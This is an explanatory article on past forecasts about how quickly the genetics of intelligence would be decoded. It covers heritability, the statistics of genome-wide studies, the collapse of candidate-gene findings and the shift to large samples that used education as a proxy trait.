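# Forecasts of how fast the genetics of intelligence would be decoded, from candidate genes to genome-wide studies

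## What would it mean to decode the genetics of intelligence?

The genetics of intelligence is the study of how differences in people's DNA relate to differences in how well they reason, remember and learn. Twin and family studies have pointed to a substantial genetic contribution for about a century, but they cannot identify which stretches of DNA matter. Since the 1990s, when researchers began to read individual letters of DNA in large groups of people, scientists, entrepreneurs and writers on the future have predicted when those stretches would be found and when a laboratory could estimate intelligence from a blood or saliva sample. Some of them had embryo selection in mind, in which parents using IVF would choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. Some writers on superintelligence (intellects far above today's human range) have treated stronger versions of this idea as a biological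 alternative to building superintelligent machines.

In these forecasts, "decoding" has meant several different achievements, which may be decades apart. Some terms are needed to distinguish them.

### What the tests measure, and what heritability means

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and general intelligence, or g, is the name for what the tests measure in common. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the 20th century. Every study contained a common component, which accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skill at a particular test, and from error. Nobody knows what causes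 g, but measurements of it are stable, and scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. It is usually reported as IQ, which combines the results of several tests on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers classically estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who are genetically no closer than ordinary siblings. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, cites a 1963 review in which IQ correlated at 0.87 between identical twins and at 0.53 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of 68%. Deary and colleagues put the figure at about 50% across studies of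 all ages, with estimates as low as 20–30% in children and 70% or slightly more in adults.

People often misread heritability. *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains that a heritability of 80% for height describes variation in a population, not the share of one person's height that comes from genes. The figure can change when the population or its surroundings change. Heritability also doesn't measure how much genes matter to building a trait. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers: genes build the human hand, yet much of the variation in how many fingers people have comes from accidents with machines and power tools.

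Forecasters could infer from high heritability that there were genetic variants to find, but not how many. Five variants that each explain 10% of IQ differences add up to 50%, and so do ten thousand variants that each explain 0.005%. Most of the disagreement about dates comes from different assumptions about the number of variants.

### Looking for the variants

The human genome has about three billion letters, nearly all of which are the same in everyone. A variant, or SNP, is a single position where people commonly have different letters. Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so they can have zero, one or two copies of a particular letter at that position. To test a variant, researchers check whether people with more copies of a particular letter score higher or lower on average.

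In a candidate-gene study, researchers test one or a few variants chosen in advance because of what the gene is thought to do, such as affect a chemical messenger in the brain. Thousands of these studies appeared in the 1990s, when reading each variant was slow and expensive. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers test hundreds of thousands to millions of variants without choosing candidates in advance. This became affordable in the 2000s with the SNP array, a chip that reads a large set of variants at once. An array covers only a fraction of the variants people carry, but neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a measured variant can stand in for an unmeasured one nearby. This also makes it hard to tell which of the neighbouring variants affects the trait.

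Testing so many variants requires a strict standard of proof. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if no real link exists, and researchers ordinarily accept anything below 0.05. If they tested a million variants with no effect on intelligence, about 50,000 would pass. To correct for this, they can divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 5 in 100 million. A variant with a p-value below this threshold is called a genome-wide significant hit.

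The figure of a million depends on the structure of the genome, not on the number of variants on a particular chip. Neighbouring variants carry some of the same information, so tests of them are not fully independent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the estimate that, in people of European descent, testing every common variant in 500,000 letters of DNA amounts to about 150 independent tests. For the genome's three billion letters, that makes about 900,000. In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) say the strict threshold arose from concern about the many false positives in candidate-gene studies, and they credit it with making the field's results reproducible.

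The strict genome-wide significance threshold causes studies to miss real effects. In a worked example from University of Helsinki course notes, a variant explains 2% of the differences in a trait and researchers study 500 people. The variant has a 90% chance of passing the ordinary significance threshold but only a 1.3% chance of passing the genome-wide one.

Researchers can estimate how much the variants matter without finding any of them. Among thousands of unrelated people, some pairs happen to share slightly more DNA than others, and researchers check whether those pairs also have more similar test scores. This gives an estimate of SNP heritability, the share of trait differences that measured common variants could explain together if their effects were known exactly. For intelligence, Deary and colleagues put it at about 20–30%, well under the twin figure. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues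 (2026) point out in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* that SNP heritability sets an upper bound on prediction from those variants.

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the contributions of many variants. Each variant's contribution is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2) multiplied by the effect that a GWAS estimated for it. The score can include variants that did not reach genome-wide significance, because weak evidence can still improve prediction. Variance explained, written R², measures how good the score is. It is the share of trait differences that the score accounts for, and it equals the square of the score's correlation with the trait.

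*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) reports a score that explains 12% of the variance (R²) in cognitive ability in early adulthood, a correlation of about 0.35. That is plenty for comparing groups of high and low scorers, but it helps very little in predicting one person's IQ. Knowing the score reduces the standard deviation of the error in a guess at someone's IQ from 15 points to about 14.

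A score can predict intelligence partly because parents pass on surroundings along with DNA, so children with high scores also tend to grow up in homes that favour test-taking. Comparing siblings removes this influence, because which of a parent's two copies a child receives is, as Lee and Morris (2025) put it, like a fair coin flip. The part of the link that remains is called the direct effect. Few people with DNA on file have taken an intelligence test, so researchers often study a proxy trait recorded for far more of them, mainly years of education.

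### Four milestones

Forecasts about "the genes for intelligence" have run together at least four achievements.

1. A first variant that replicates. Researchers find a variant linked to intelligence at the genome-wide threshold, and the link turns up again in a separate group of people.
2. A useful score. A polygenic score explains a worthwhile share of IQ differences among people who took no part in the study behind it.
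3. A nearly complete score. A polygenic score captures most of the heritable part of the differences.
4. Causal knowledge. Biologists know which variants make the difference, as opposed to sitting next to the ones that do, and how they act on cells and brains.

Checking whether a score is "useful" or "nearly complete" requires a numerical threshold for each. Ten percent of the variance in intelligence is a reasonable but arbitrary threshold for "useful". According to Deary and colleagues, at around that level DNA predicts intelligence about as well as parents' socioeconomic status does. They rightly say this is of no practical use for predicting an individual's intelligence, but it is enough to rank embryos better than chance. A "nearly complete" score must explain more than half of the heritability, which is more than 25% of the variance in IQ if heritability is 50%. The SNP heritability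 of 20–30% suggests that common variants alone might barely reach that threshold.

Embryo selection requires only a score that predicts intelligence. A clinic can rank embryos without knowing why a variant is predictive, and a variant that is usually inherited together with the causal one works almost as well. Because the embryos are siblings, the score has to predict differences between siblings, so only the direct effect of the variants counts. Iterated embryo selection, a proposal to repeat the selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, would also rely on scores.

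Editing a trait requires knowing which variants cause it. Changing a variant that is merely inherited alongside the causal one does nothing for the trait and may have unwanted effects elsewhere. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled edits at ten sites and found that for a measured trait such as blood pressure, the benefit shrinks in proportion to the number of wrongly identified variants. If five of the ten are wrong and all have equal expected effects, half the gain is lost. They also write that very few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty, and guess that editing tens or hundreds of them might become technically possible in about 30 years.

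Identifying which variant in a region of the genome is causal is a harder statistical problem than finding the region. In a study of n people, the evidence separating a causal variant from a nearby one is proportional to n(1 − r²), where r² is the squared correlation between the two (Visscher, Wray and colleagues, 2017, *10 Years of GWAS Discovery*). If r² is 0.99, the study has a hundredth of the evidence it would have for two uncorrelated variants. If the two are perfectly correlated, no sample size can separate them, and researchers have to turn to laboratory experiments.

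Height shows how far apart the milestones can be. A GWAS of 5.4 million people found 12,111 variants that together account for about 40% of height differences among people of European ancestry, or roughly half of the heritability. That makes height a borderline case of a nearly complete score. Yet at most of the places in the genome that GWAS has linked to traits, the causal variants and the genes they act on remain unidentified, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*.

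### Why a belief about effect sizes was a belief about dates

The number of people a study needs to find a variant depends almost entirely on how much of the variation in the trait that variant explains.

Let q be the share of trait differences that the variant explains, so that q = 0.02 means 2%, and let n be the number of people. The test statistic z is the variant's estimated effect divided by the standard error of that estimate. It has a standard deviation of 1 whether or not the variant has an effect. Its average is zero if the variant has no effect and the square root of n × q/(1 − q) if it does, which is close to the square root of nq when q is small.

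To pass the threshold of 5 in 100 million, z has to exceed 5.45 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of passing, the centre of the scatter has to lie 0.84 beyond the bar, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. So the square root of nq must equal 5.45 + 0.84 = 6.29. Squaring gives nq ≈ 40, and therefore

n ≈ 40/q.

The table applies the rule and adds what each effect means in IQ points, for a variant whose two letters are equally common.

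| Share of IQ differences explained | IQ points per copy | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 40,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.3 | 200,000 |

Detecting a variant with half the effect in IQ points takes a study four times as large. More careful calculations support this rule. In the Helsinki notes, a 90% chance of detecting a variant requires 2,230 people if it explains 2% of the variance and 9,030 if it explains 0.5%. *Educational Attainment*, a GWAS of 9,538 Australians, added artificial effects to simulated data and detected the 0.5% variant 80% of the time.

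As the table shows, a forecast made around 2000 depended on a guess about the size of the largest effects. If the largest variants each explained 2% of the variance, finding them would take 2,000 volunteers, whom one university group could recruit and test in a few years. If they explained 0.5%, several groups would have to pool their data. If they explained 0.02%, the work would take 200,000 people with both DNA and test scores, and would have to wait for cheap arrays and funding for a national collection. Studies of intelligence first passed 200,000 people in 2018. Two forecasters who agreed about everything else, including heritability and the pace of technology, could still differ by more than a decade because of this one guess, which neither could check. Most guessed too high, and the biggest effects turned out to be, in Plomin's words, "much smaller than anyone anticipated".

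Some researchers saw fairly early that samples were too small. *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM*, published in 2007, tested two candidate genes in a full sample of 644 people, which was enough to rule out an effect of 2%. But its discussion put typical effects at 0.1%, concluded that most studies had been far too small, and suggested that the field might need many markers and thousands of people. By the 40/q rule, an effect of 0.1% requires 40,000 people, several times more than the paper suggested.

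The rule gives the odds of detecting one particular variant. Where many variants have similar effects, a smaller study will detect some by luck. The Australian simulation gave a 13% chance of detecting a 0.2% effect with less than half the 20,000 people the rule requires, so if a hundred such variants had existed, about thirteen should have shown up. A first hit can therefore come well before the date the rule suggests for a typical variant. However, an unreliable test, or a measured variant that imperfectly tracks the causal one, lowers the effective q and raises the number of people needed. If the measured variant captures 80% of the information in the causal one, the study needs 25% more people.

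Forecasts that extend a trend can also mislead, because small studies discover almost nothing and discoveries climb quickly only past a certain size. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* describes this pattern across many human traits. Before studies reach that size, a run of empty results looks much the same whether success is two years away or twenty.

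### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what it predicts, by when, and which of the four milestones that outcome corresponds to. If the forecaster gave a number, such as a share of variance or a count of variants, that number replaces the general threshold of 10% or 25%. Education counts as a proxy trait, so results for it settle a forecast about intelligence only if the forecaster allowed for them.

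Most of the interesting forecasts are vaguer than this, so scoring them requires some conventions. "Soon" and "in a few years" count as five years from publication, "a decade" as ten, and "a generation" as thirty. A forecast that gives a range of dates is judged at the end of the range. If the wording fits two milestones, the forecast is judged against the easier one. A claim with no date can be judged on how the genetics works, but not on timing.

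Conditional forecasts need separate treatment, because several of the best-informed people predicted what a given sample size would deliver without saying when anyone would assemble it. Such a prediction can be checked against the results only if the sample was assembled. If a forecaster also gave a confident date for assembling it, that date is a separate forecast.

Sceptics' forecasts are judged the same way. "Not within ten years" is right if ten years passed without the milestone and wrong otherwise, whatever the reasons given. "Never" is wrong once the milestone arrives. If it has not arrived by December 2026, the forecast stays open rather than counting as right. For optimists who missed, how far off they were matters more than the fact that they missed, and a ratio expresses this best. Someone who promised a result in five years and saw it in fifteen was off by a factor of three. If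 the result still has not come, the ratio is a minimum and keeps growing.

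## What did researchers expect in the 1990s and 2000s, and why did the candidate genes fail?

Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, began looking for the genes behind IQ in the early 1990s. He led the most persistent search of the period and made its best-known forecasts. He thought many genes contributed, each with a small effect, and never expected to find a single "gene for intelligence". By "small" he meant something like 1% of the differences in IQ between people, and his team set out to find effects of that size.

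### Plomin's search

Linkage analysis, the standard method for finding disease genes, traces stretches of DNA through families. It could not detect a gene that explains less than about 10% of the variation in a trait, so Plomin compared unrelated children instead. If one form of a gene raises IQ, it should be more common among very bright children than among average ones, and comparing extremes gives more information per child than a random sample would. Covering the genome with 3,500 markers (places where DNA is known to vary) in 400 children would have taken 1.4 million readings, which was too expensive. The team started with markers in or near genes that matter to the nervous system.

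In 1994 researchers reported two markers whose frequencies differed between children with high and low IQs. By the following year they had tested 100 markers and found none whose link to IQ held up in a second group. Petrill, Ball and colleagues (1998), in *Failure To Replicate a QTL Association*, retested another early find, the marker EST00083. (A QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a place in the genome that affects a measurable trait.) The link held in 51 high-IQ and 51 average children but not in a further 40 extreme scorers.

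In 1998, Michael Chorney, Plomin and their colleagues reported a link between IQ and IGF2R, a gene on chromosome 6 that codes for a receptor for an insulin-like hormone. Their paper, *A Quantitative Trait Locus Associated With Cognitive Ability in Children*, reached the newspapers. One form of the gene made up 30% of the copies in 51 children with an average IQ of 136, compared with 16% in 51 children with an average IQ of 103. In a second comparison, the figures were 34% in 52 people with estimated IQs above 160 and 17% in 50 people of average IQ. According to the University of Alberta's *Research and Teaching Showcase*, the team had examined 37 genes on the same arm of the chromosome, and this one accounted for 2% of the differences in IQ, or about 4 points.

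Pooling the two comparisons gives a p-value of about 2 in 10,000. That was persuasive by the standards of the 1990s, and the study included a replication. The genome-wide threshold that researchers later adopted is about 4,000 times stricter.

### The forecasts

News of IGF2R soon reached people who hoped to enhance human abilities. *An IQ Gene*, a post that John K. Clark sent to a transhumanist mailing list in May 1998, reported that Plomin was confident more such discoveries would come soon. After the *New York Times* covered the result, Clark posted again with Plomin's estimate that about 50 genes were probably involved. If 50 genes accounted for a heritability of 50%, each would explain 1% of the variance on average. By the 40/q rule, a study of 4,000 people could find a typical one, so anyone who accepted Plomin's estimate could reasonably be optimistic about dates.

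Two years later, Plomin and Crabbe (2000) made the boldest forecast. They predicted in *DNA* that "in a few years" many areas of psychology would be awash in "specific genes responsible for the widespread influence of genetics on behavior". At about the same time, Plomin's team made the same prediction for cognitive abilities, once the full human DNA sequence and its variants were known. If "a few years" means five, the forecast should have come true by late 2005.

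Plomin had reason to be hopeful, because his team had found a cheaper way to search DNA. It mixed the DNA of everyone in a group and measured the mixture, which cut those 1.4 million readings to 7,000. In a first run on chromosomes 4 and 22, 17 of 213 markers differed between bright and average children at p below 0.05, when about ten would be expected by chance. The team tested the ten most promising in a second pair of groups, and four differed again. When it then read each child's DNA individually, one marker passed every test and two more nearly did, and the team nominated all three as contributors to intelligence. But the finished scan, published in 2001, covered 1,842 markers, and none passed all of its stages.

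Hill, Chorney and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Quantitative Trait Locus Not Associated with Cognitive Ability in Children* that the link between IGF2R and cognitive ability had also failed to replicate. Chorney and Plomin, both coauthors, had worked on the original study, which appeared in the same journal.

All this did little to reduce the optimism. In the year the forecast was due to come true, Plomin and Asbury (2005) still described the "flood of molecular genetic research" in *Nature and Nurture* as the most exciting development in their field, although that research had given psychology few genes to work with.

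### Turkheimer's gloomy prospect

The main contrary forecast appeared within a month of Plomin and Crabbe's. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, published *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* in October 2000. He accepted that intelligence and every other behavioural trait are heritable, but doubted that heritability would lead researchers to individual genes they could understand.

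Turkheimer took the phrase "gloomy prospect" from Plomin. In 1987 Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family turn out so different. They used the phrase for the possibility that the causes are accidents, illnesses and other chance events, with no pattern for a scientist to find. In the Psychiatry at the Margins interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, Turkheimer recalled that Plomin had raised the idea only to dismiss it, and that the gloom referred to the ambitions of scientists, not to the people they study.

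Turkheimer thought the dismissed possibility was true. With Mary Waldron, he had reviewed 43 studies that measured differences between siblings' environments. Statistical estimates attributed half or more of the variation in how people turn out to nongenetic influences that make siblings differ, but the specific events researchers had measured accounted for less than 2% in the median study. He expected the search for genes to run into the same problem. Genes act through a long developmental process in which each step depends on the surroundings and on other genes, so a gene's effect in one group of people might not carry over to the next. He predicted that investigators would find small correlations that changed unpredictably between experiments and never added up to a theory. He expected exceptions to be rare, and rarer the more complex the behaviour.

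This described the next ten years of candidate-gene research very well. However, Turkheimer predicted less than his reputation as the great sceptic suggests. He gave no dates or sample sizes, so nobody can score him on timing. He took it for granted that genes and behaviour are correlated, and even allowed that the summed effects of genes might be "what is predictable about human development", though he added that this was also the least interesting thing about it. A polygenic score that predicts IQ without explaining it would therefore not contradict him. His forecast was about causal knowledge, the last of the four milestones. He still held to it in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later* (Turkheimer, 2016), where he argued that the general findings of behaviour genetics replicate well but specific claims about how genes shape behaviour do not.

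### Two large retests

By 2010 researchers had linked at least 16 genes to IQ at p below 0.05. Their samples ranged from 102 to 1,113 people, apart from one of 3,195. Only three of the genes had shown a link in more than one independent sample.

Rizzi, Arias-Vasquez and colleagues (2010), in *The ATXN1 and TRIM31 genes are related to intelligence*, retested 15 of the 16. They began with 606 children from families in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The children's IQs averaged 101, with an ordinary spread. The data covered 18 of the specific variants that earlier studies had singled out, and none was associated with IQ at p < 0.10.

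They also tested 672 variants in and around the 15 genes, in case the earlier studies had the right gene but the wrong variant. Seventeen had p-values below 0.05, half the roughly 34 that chance would produce if the tests were independent. They aren't, so the comparison is rough. Five of the 17 were among the 88 variants tested in IGF2R, where chance would produce four or five. Rizzi and colleagues then added four more samples, for a total of 4,963 people, and none of the 17 passed a significance threshold adjusted for the number of tests.

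This study's weak point is its first stage, which used 606 children. That sample gave it an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 1.3% of the differences in IQ, so a variant with a smaller effect could easily have been missed and never tested in the larger samples. The psychologist Christopher Chabris and a group made up largely of economists and sociologists avoided this problem by using large samples from the start. In *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* (Chabris, Hebert and colleagues, 2011; published in *Psychological Science* in 2012), they tested every variant from a 2009 review of the field that their largest dataset contained. There were 13 variants, but two of them together define a form of the gene APOE called e4, which left 12 genetic differences to test.

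The researchers used three samples. The Wisconsin Longitudinal Study follows people who finished high school in 1957 and their siblings, and has their 11th-grade intelligence test scores. The Framingham Heart Study gave several cognitive tests to people aged about 40 to 100 in a Massachusetts town. The Swedish sample consisted of male twins who had taken the army's tests at about 18, when a good score could get them a better posting. Data on two of the 12 genetic differences were available only in the Wisconsin sample.

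| Sample | People | Tests | Significant results expected if every variant explained 0.1% | Significant results found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 5,571 | 12 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Framingham | 1,759 | 10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Sweden | 2,441 | 10 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Total | 9,771 | 32 | 14.7 | 1 |

"Significant" here means the ordinary standard of p below 0.05. If none of the variants had any effect, 32 tests would still produce 1.6 significant results on average, so the candidates did slightly worse than chance. The expected total of 14.7 does not account for some participants being related, and a more cautious calculation gives 10.6. Even on the cautious figures, if all 12 variants explained 0.1% each, the chance of getting one significant result or none would be about 1 in 60,000.

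That rules out the idea that most of the variants had effects of even this size. Some could still have an effect, and Chabris and colleagues said they could not exclude a few effects above 0.1%. But when they pooled the three samples, they could exclude any effect larger than 1.3 IQ points. The original studies had typically claimed effects much larger than that.

Mislabelled DNA samples would also produce a long run of null results, so Chabris and colleagues tested their data for two links that medical researchers had firmly established. They found both, which showed that the method could detect a small genetic effect. People in Wisconsin with at least one copy of APOE e4 were more likely to report a parent with Alzheimer's disease (p < 0.0001). Those with zero, one or two copies of a particular letter in the gene FTO had average body mass indexes of 27.5, 27.9 and 28.3, as earlier studies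 of obesity would suggest.

They also tested whether DNA mattered to intelligence in these people at all. Using the Swedish sample, they estimated that about 630,000 common variants together accounted for 47% of the differences in g. With roughly 1,600 unrelated men, the margin of error was about 40 percentage points either way, but the estimate was still above zero. Later studies lowered it to 20–30%. The men's scores were linked to their DNA as a whole, though not to the well-known candidate genes, as one would expect if a very large number of variants had tiny effects.

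If the candidates had real effects that varied with the environment, as Turkheimer's explanation implies, large samples from different places should show substantial effects of different sizes and signs. One variant, in a gene called SSADH, fits this pattern slightly. It was the only significant result in Framingham, and it came closest to significance in Sweden, but in the opposite direction. Estimates for the other variants were mostly close to zero everywhere. Small samples and loose standards can explain the candidates' failure without appealing to the complexity of human development.

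### How the false positives arose

A typical study of 400 people has only about a 10% chance of finding, at p below 0.05, a variant that really explains 0.1% of the differences in IQ. This chance is called the study's power. The 0.1% figure comes from a pooled analysis of 46 studies of COMT, one of the most popular candidate genes, and Chabris and colleagues thought even this was probably too high.

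Next comes the question of how many of the variants that researchers chose to test were real. Choosing a gene because it is active in the brain sounds like a strong filter, but Plomin's team pointed out that, by the estimates of the time, 30,000 genes fit that description. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the tested variants has a real effect. Then out of 10,000 tests:

- 100 involve a real variant, and with 10% power, 10 of them give p below 0.05.
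- 9,900 involve a variant with no effect, and 5% of them, or 495, give p below 0.05 anyway.

So there are 505 significant results, of which 10 are true. That is about 2%. In general, if π is the share of tested variants that are real, P is the power and α is the significance threshold, the true share of the significant results is

πP / (πP + (1 − π)α).

The studies would have added almost no information even if 1 in 10 of the tested variants were real, rather than 1 in 100. A higher share is plausible because intelligence turned out to involve thousands of variants, but the more there are, the less each one explains on average. If 1 in 10 is real and a typical one explains 0.02% of the variance, a study of 400 people has a power of about 6%, barely above the 5% rate at which variants with no effect pass. About 12% of the significant results would then be true, compared with 10% of variants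 picked at random.

Researchers needed both larger samples and a far stricter significance threshold. Raising the power from 10% to 80% in the original example would give 80 true results, but with the same threshold there would still be 495 false ones, so 86% of the findings would be wrong.

Replication wasn't much protection either. If another study of the same size retested all 505 findings and counted any significant effect in the same direction as a success, one of the 10 true findings would pass, along with about 12 of the 495 false ones. More than 90% of the "replicated" findings would be false. This largely explains the apparent replications of IGF2R and of CHRM2, a gene for a receptor that responds to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. In 2007 *Exploring the functional role of the CHRM2 gene in human cognition* called CHRM2 the best replicated gene for general intelligence, based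 on an American study that attributed 1% of the differences in IQ to it and on several follow-ups. Rizzi and colleagues had data on six of the CHRM2 variants behind these claims, and their p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.98. Chabris and colleagues tested two and found no association in any of the three samples.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 400 people, a variant can reach p below 0.05 only if it appears to explain at least about 1% of the differences in IQ. If it truly explains 0.1%, it will pass only when luck inflates its estimated effect in IQ points roughly threefold. I suspect this exaggeration distorted the forecasts more than anything else.

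The effects of 1% or 2% published around 2005 mostly reflected the size of the studies. Anyone who relied on them would have concluded that a few thousand volunteers would be enough. Rizzi and colleagues, for instance, judged their first sample adequate because it could detect effects of the size already published.

Flexible analysis increased the number of false findings. A team with DNA and test scores can look at verbal, non-verbal or overall IQ, at boys or girls, and at several variants in a gene, and can either compare carriers with non-carriers or count copies of a variant. Five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one false hit from 5% to 23%, which in the example would turn 495 false findings into about 2,240. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who tries a second analysis after the first one fails usually has a sensible reason.

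The main result of Rizzi and colleagues shows how easily a false positive can arise, even in a paper meant to weed out false claims. Besides the candidate genes, they searched 29,451 variants in regions implicated by earlier studies and tested the most promising ones further. None held up in the full sample of 4,963 people. But when they combined only the two samples of families with ADHD, five variants passed the corrected threshold, including one in ATXN1 and one in TRIM31, with effects of up to 4 IQ points. They concluded that these variants might matter to IQ in people with a psychiatric disorder. However, 606 of the 822 people in that combined group were the children whose data they had used to select the variants. Only the other 216 provided new evidence, and among them the five p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.49, so chance is a simpler explanation than a special link with ADHD.

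Selective publication also distorted the evidence, because researchers often left negative results unpublished. Chabris and colleagues counted 11 earlier studies of intelligence and one variant of BDNF, a gene involved in the growth of nerve cells. The studies had an average of 382 people, and nine of them reported a link. If the variant explained 0.1% of the differences in intelligence, about one of the 11 studies should have found it. Even if it explained 1%, only five or six should have. Nine is too many for any plausible effect, so null results must have gone unpublished or the analyses must have been flexible, and probably both. In the Wisconsin sample, the variant explained 0.02%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

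Differences in ancestry can create a false link even in a large, honestly reported study. The frequencies of DNA letters vary between populations for historical reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose a sample contains two groups of equal size, one of which averages 5 IQ points higher because its schools are better. If a letter has a frequency of 40% in that group and 20% in the other, it will appear to explain about 0.25% of the differences in IQ across the whole sample, even though it has no effect on IQ. That is more than twice the effect of the real variant in the example. Plomin's team knew this could happen, so it restricted its samples to children of European descent and collected DNA from parents to test for links within families. Its false leads therefore probably came mainly from small samples, with ancestry a minor cause.

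### Was the method defensible?

Chabris and colleagues defended the researchers whose findings they overturned. They wrote that before genome-wide studies, it seemed reasonable to expect some variants with large effects, and reading DNA cost orders of magnitude more than it did by 2011. That is a fair defense of the small samples, but the loose standard of proof is harder to excuse, because Plomin's staged scan had shown by 2001 that a team on a 1990s budget could catch its own false positives.

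The scientific case for candidate genes was that a link with intelligence is more believable if researchers already know that the gene affects the brain, so they can accept weaker statistical evidence for it. SSADH was an especially strong candidate. The gene helps to break down GABA, one of the brain's main chemical messengers, and rare mutations in it cause intellectual disability and seizures. Plomin's group reported in 2004 that a common variant in the gene was linked to ordinary differences in intelligence. But in the pooled data from Chabris and colleagues' three samples, the effect is about a tenth of an IQ point per copy, well within the margin of error. A gene can therefore be essential to the brain even if its common variants have almost no effect on intelligence.

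Other researchers tested groups of genes that work together, reasoning that many small effects might add up to a detectable one. One such study linked intelligence to the genes for heterotrimeric G proteins, which relay signals from a cell's surface to its interior. *Functional Gene Group Analysis Indicates No Role for Heterotrimeric G Proteins*, published in 2014, repeated the analysis with better coverage of the genes and a wider range of samples, and found no significant link in any sample or in all of them combined. Two of the samples had test scores from both childhood and old age, so the participants' age could not explain why the two studies' results differed.

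APOE is an exception, a gene for which the candidate-gene method worked. Deary and colleagues describe a reliable link between its e4 form and slightly lower cognitive function at older ages, accounting for around 1% of the differences, and say that no other common variant comes close. When testing a single variant with an effect that large, a study of about 800 people has an 80% chance of a result at p below 0.05. Researchers also had an unusually strong reason to test APOE, since they already knew that e4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

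But APOE is weak evidence that researchers were close to finding the genes for intelligence. Among the Wisconsin students, tested at about 16 or 17, carriers of e4 differed from everyone else by 0.04 IQ points, with a p-value of 0.92. The variant seems to affect how much cognitive ability declines with age, but to have hardly any effect on ability earlier in life. The other candidates failed even in older people, as nine of the ten variants tested in the middle-aged and elderly Framingham participants showed no effect.

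Chabris and colleagues advised social scientists to copy medical geneticists, who had stopped testing a few hand-picked genes and were pooling their data in international consortia. The IGF2R study had used about 200 people. Chabris and colleagues calculated that 100,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the genome-wide threshold, a variant that explains as little as 0.04% of the variation in a trait.

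## How did discoveries grow with sample size?

Plomin's team was already searching the whole genome when Chabris and colleagues called for samples of 100,000. In *Genome-wide quantitative trait locus association scan of general cognitive ability*, Butcher, Davis and colleagues (2008) screened about 450,000 variants in seven-year-old twins from England and Wales. That was nearly 250 times as many markers as in the team's 2001 scan.

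Running an array for every child was still too expensive, so the team again pooled DNA within groups, comparing 458 children with low scores to 402 with high scores. They chose the 47 most promising variants, because one follow-up panel could hold about that many, and successfully read 37 of them in 2,782 other children. Six were linked to g at p below 0.05, when chance would produce about two. Only one remained significant after correcting for 37 tests, and it appeared to explain 0.4% of the differences in g.

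Butcher and colleagues had expected a few larger effects. They suggested that the main result of such scans might be to rule out large effects, and they called for much bigger samples. Their own scan could not rule out much, because a variant had to stand out in the noisy mixtures before anyone tested it properly. They also combined the six variants into an early polygenic score, which explained 1.1% of the differences in g. But they had picked the six using the same children. In a sample of that size, any variant that passed would appear to explain at least 0.1%, so even six false positives would together have appeared to explain 0.6% or more.

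Davies, Tenesa and colleagues (2011), in *Genome-wide association studies establish that human intelligence is highly heritable and polygenic*, ran a cleaner test that genotyped each of 3,511 unrelated adults at about 550,000 variants. No variant reached genome-wide significance, as Kirkpatrick, McGue and colleagues (2014) point out in *Results of a “GWAS Plus”*. This counted against the older forecasts. If 50 common variants had each explained 1% of the differences in intelligence, as Plomin's 1998 numbers implied, a study of this size should have found about two-thirds of them.

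Yet the same data showed a strong genetic signal. Davies and colleagues estimated that common variants together accounted for 40% of the differences in scores on tests of learned knowledge and 51% on tests of reasoning. Longer chromosomes accounted for more, as expected if the relevant variants are scattered across the genome. Like the estimate Chabris and colleagues made from the Swedish twins, these figures were rough and turned out too high, but they were well above zero.

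The next few studies found no significant variants either. Todd Lencz's team studied 5,000 people, Kirkpatrick's team 7,100, and Beben Benyamin's team 17,989 children.

### Education as a proxy trait

Few people had both DNA and test scores on file, so researchers turned to years of education, which many medical studies had already recorded. In 2011, the Australian GWAS *Educational Attainment* argued for this approach, citing correlations of up to 0.8 between education and cognitive performance.

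A study that uses schooling as a proxy for intelligence needs a larger sample. Suppose a variant affects schooling only by affecting intelligence, and the correlation between intelligence and schooling is r. The variant explains r² times as much of the variation in schooling as in intelligence, so a study of schooling needs 1/r² times as many people to detect it. That is 1.6 times as many if the correlation is 0.8, and four times as many if it is 0.5. In 2013 an international consortium pooled 101,069 people with recorded schooling, more than five times as many as the largest intelligence study of the time, which was enough to make up for the weaker association at either correlation.

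The consortium found three variants that reached genome-wide significance, one for years of schooling and two for finishing college. All three replicated in another 25,490 people. Seven other variants came close to the threshold but failed to replicate, although five had effects in the expected direction, so some may have been real.

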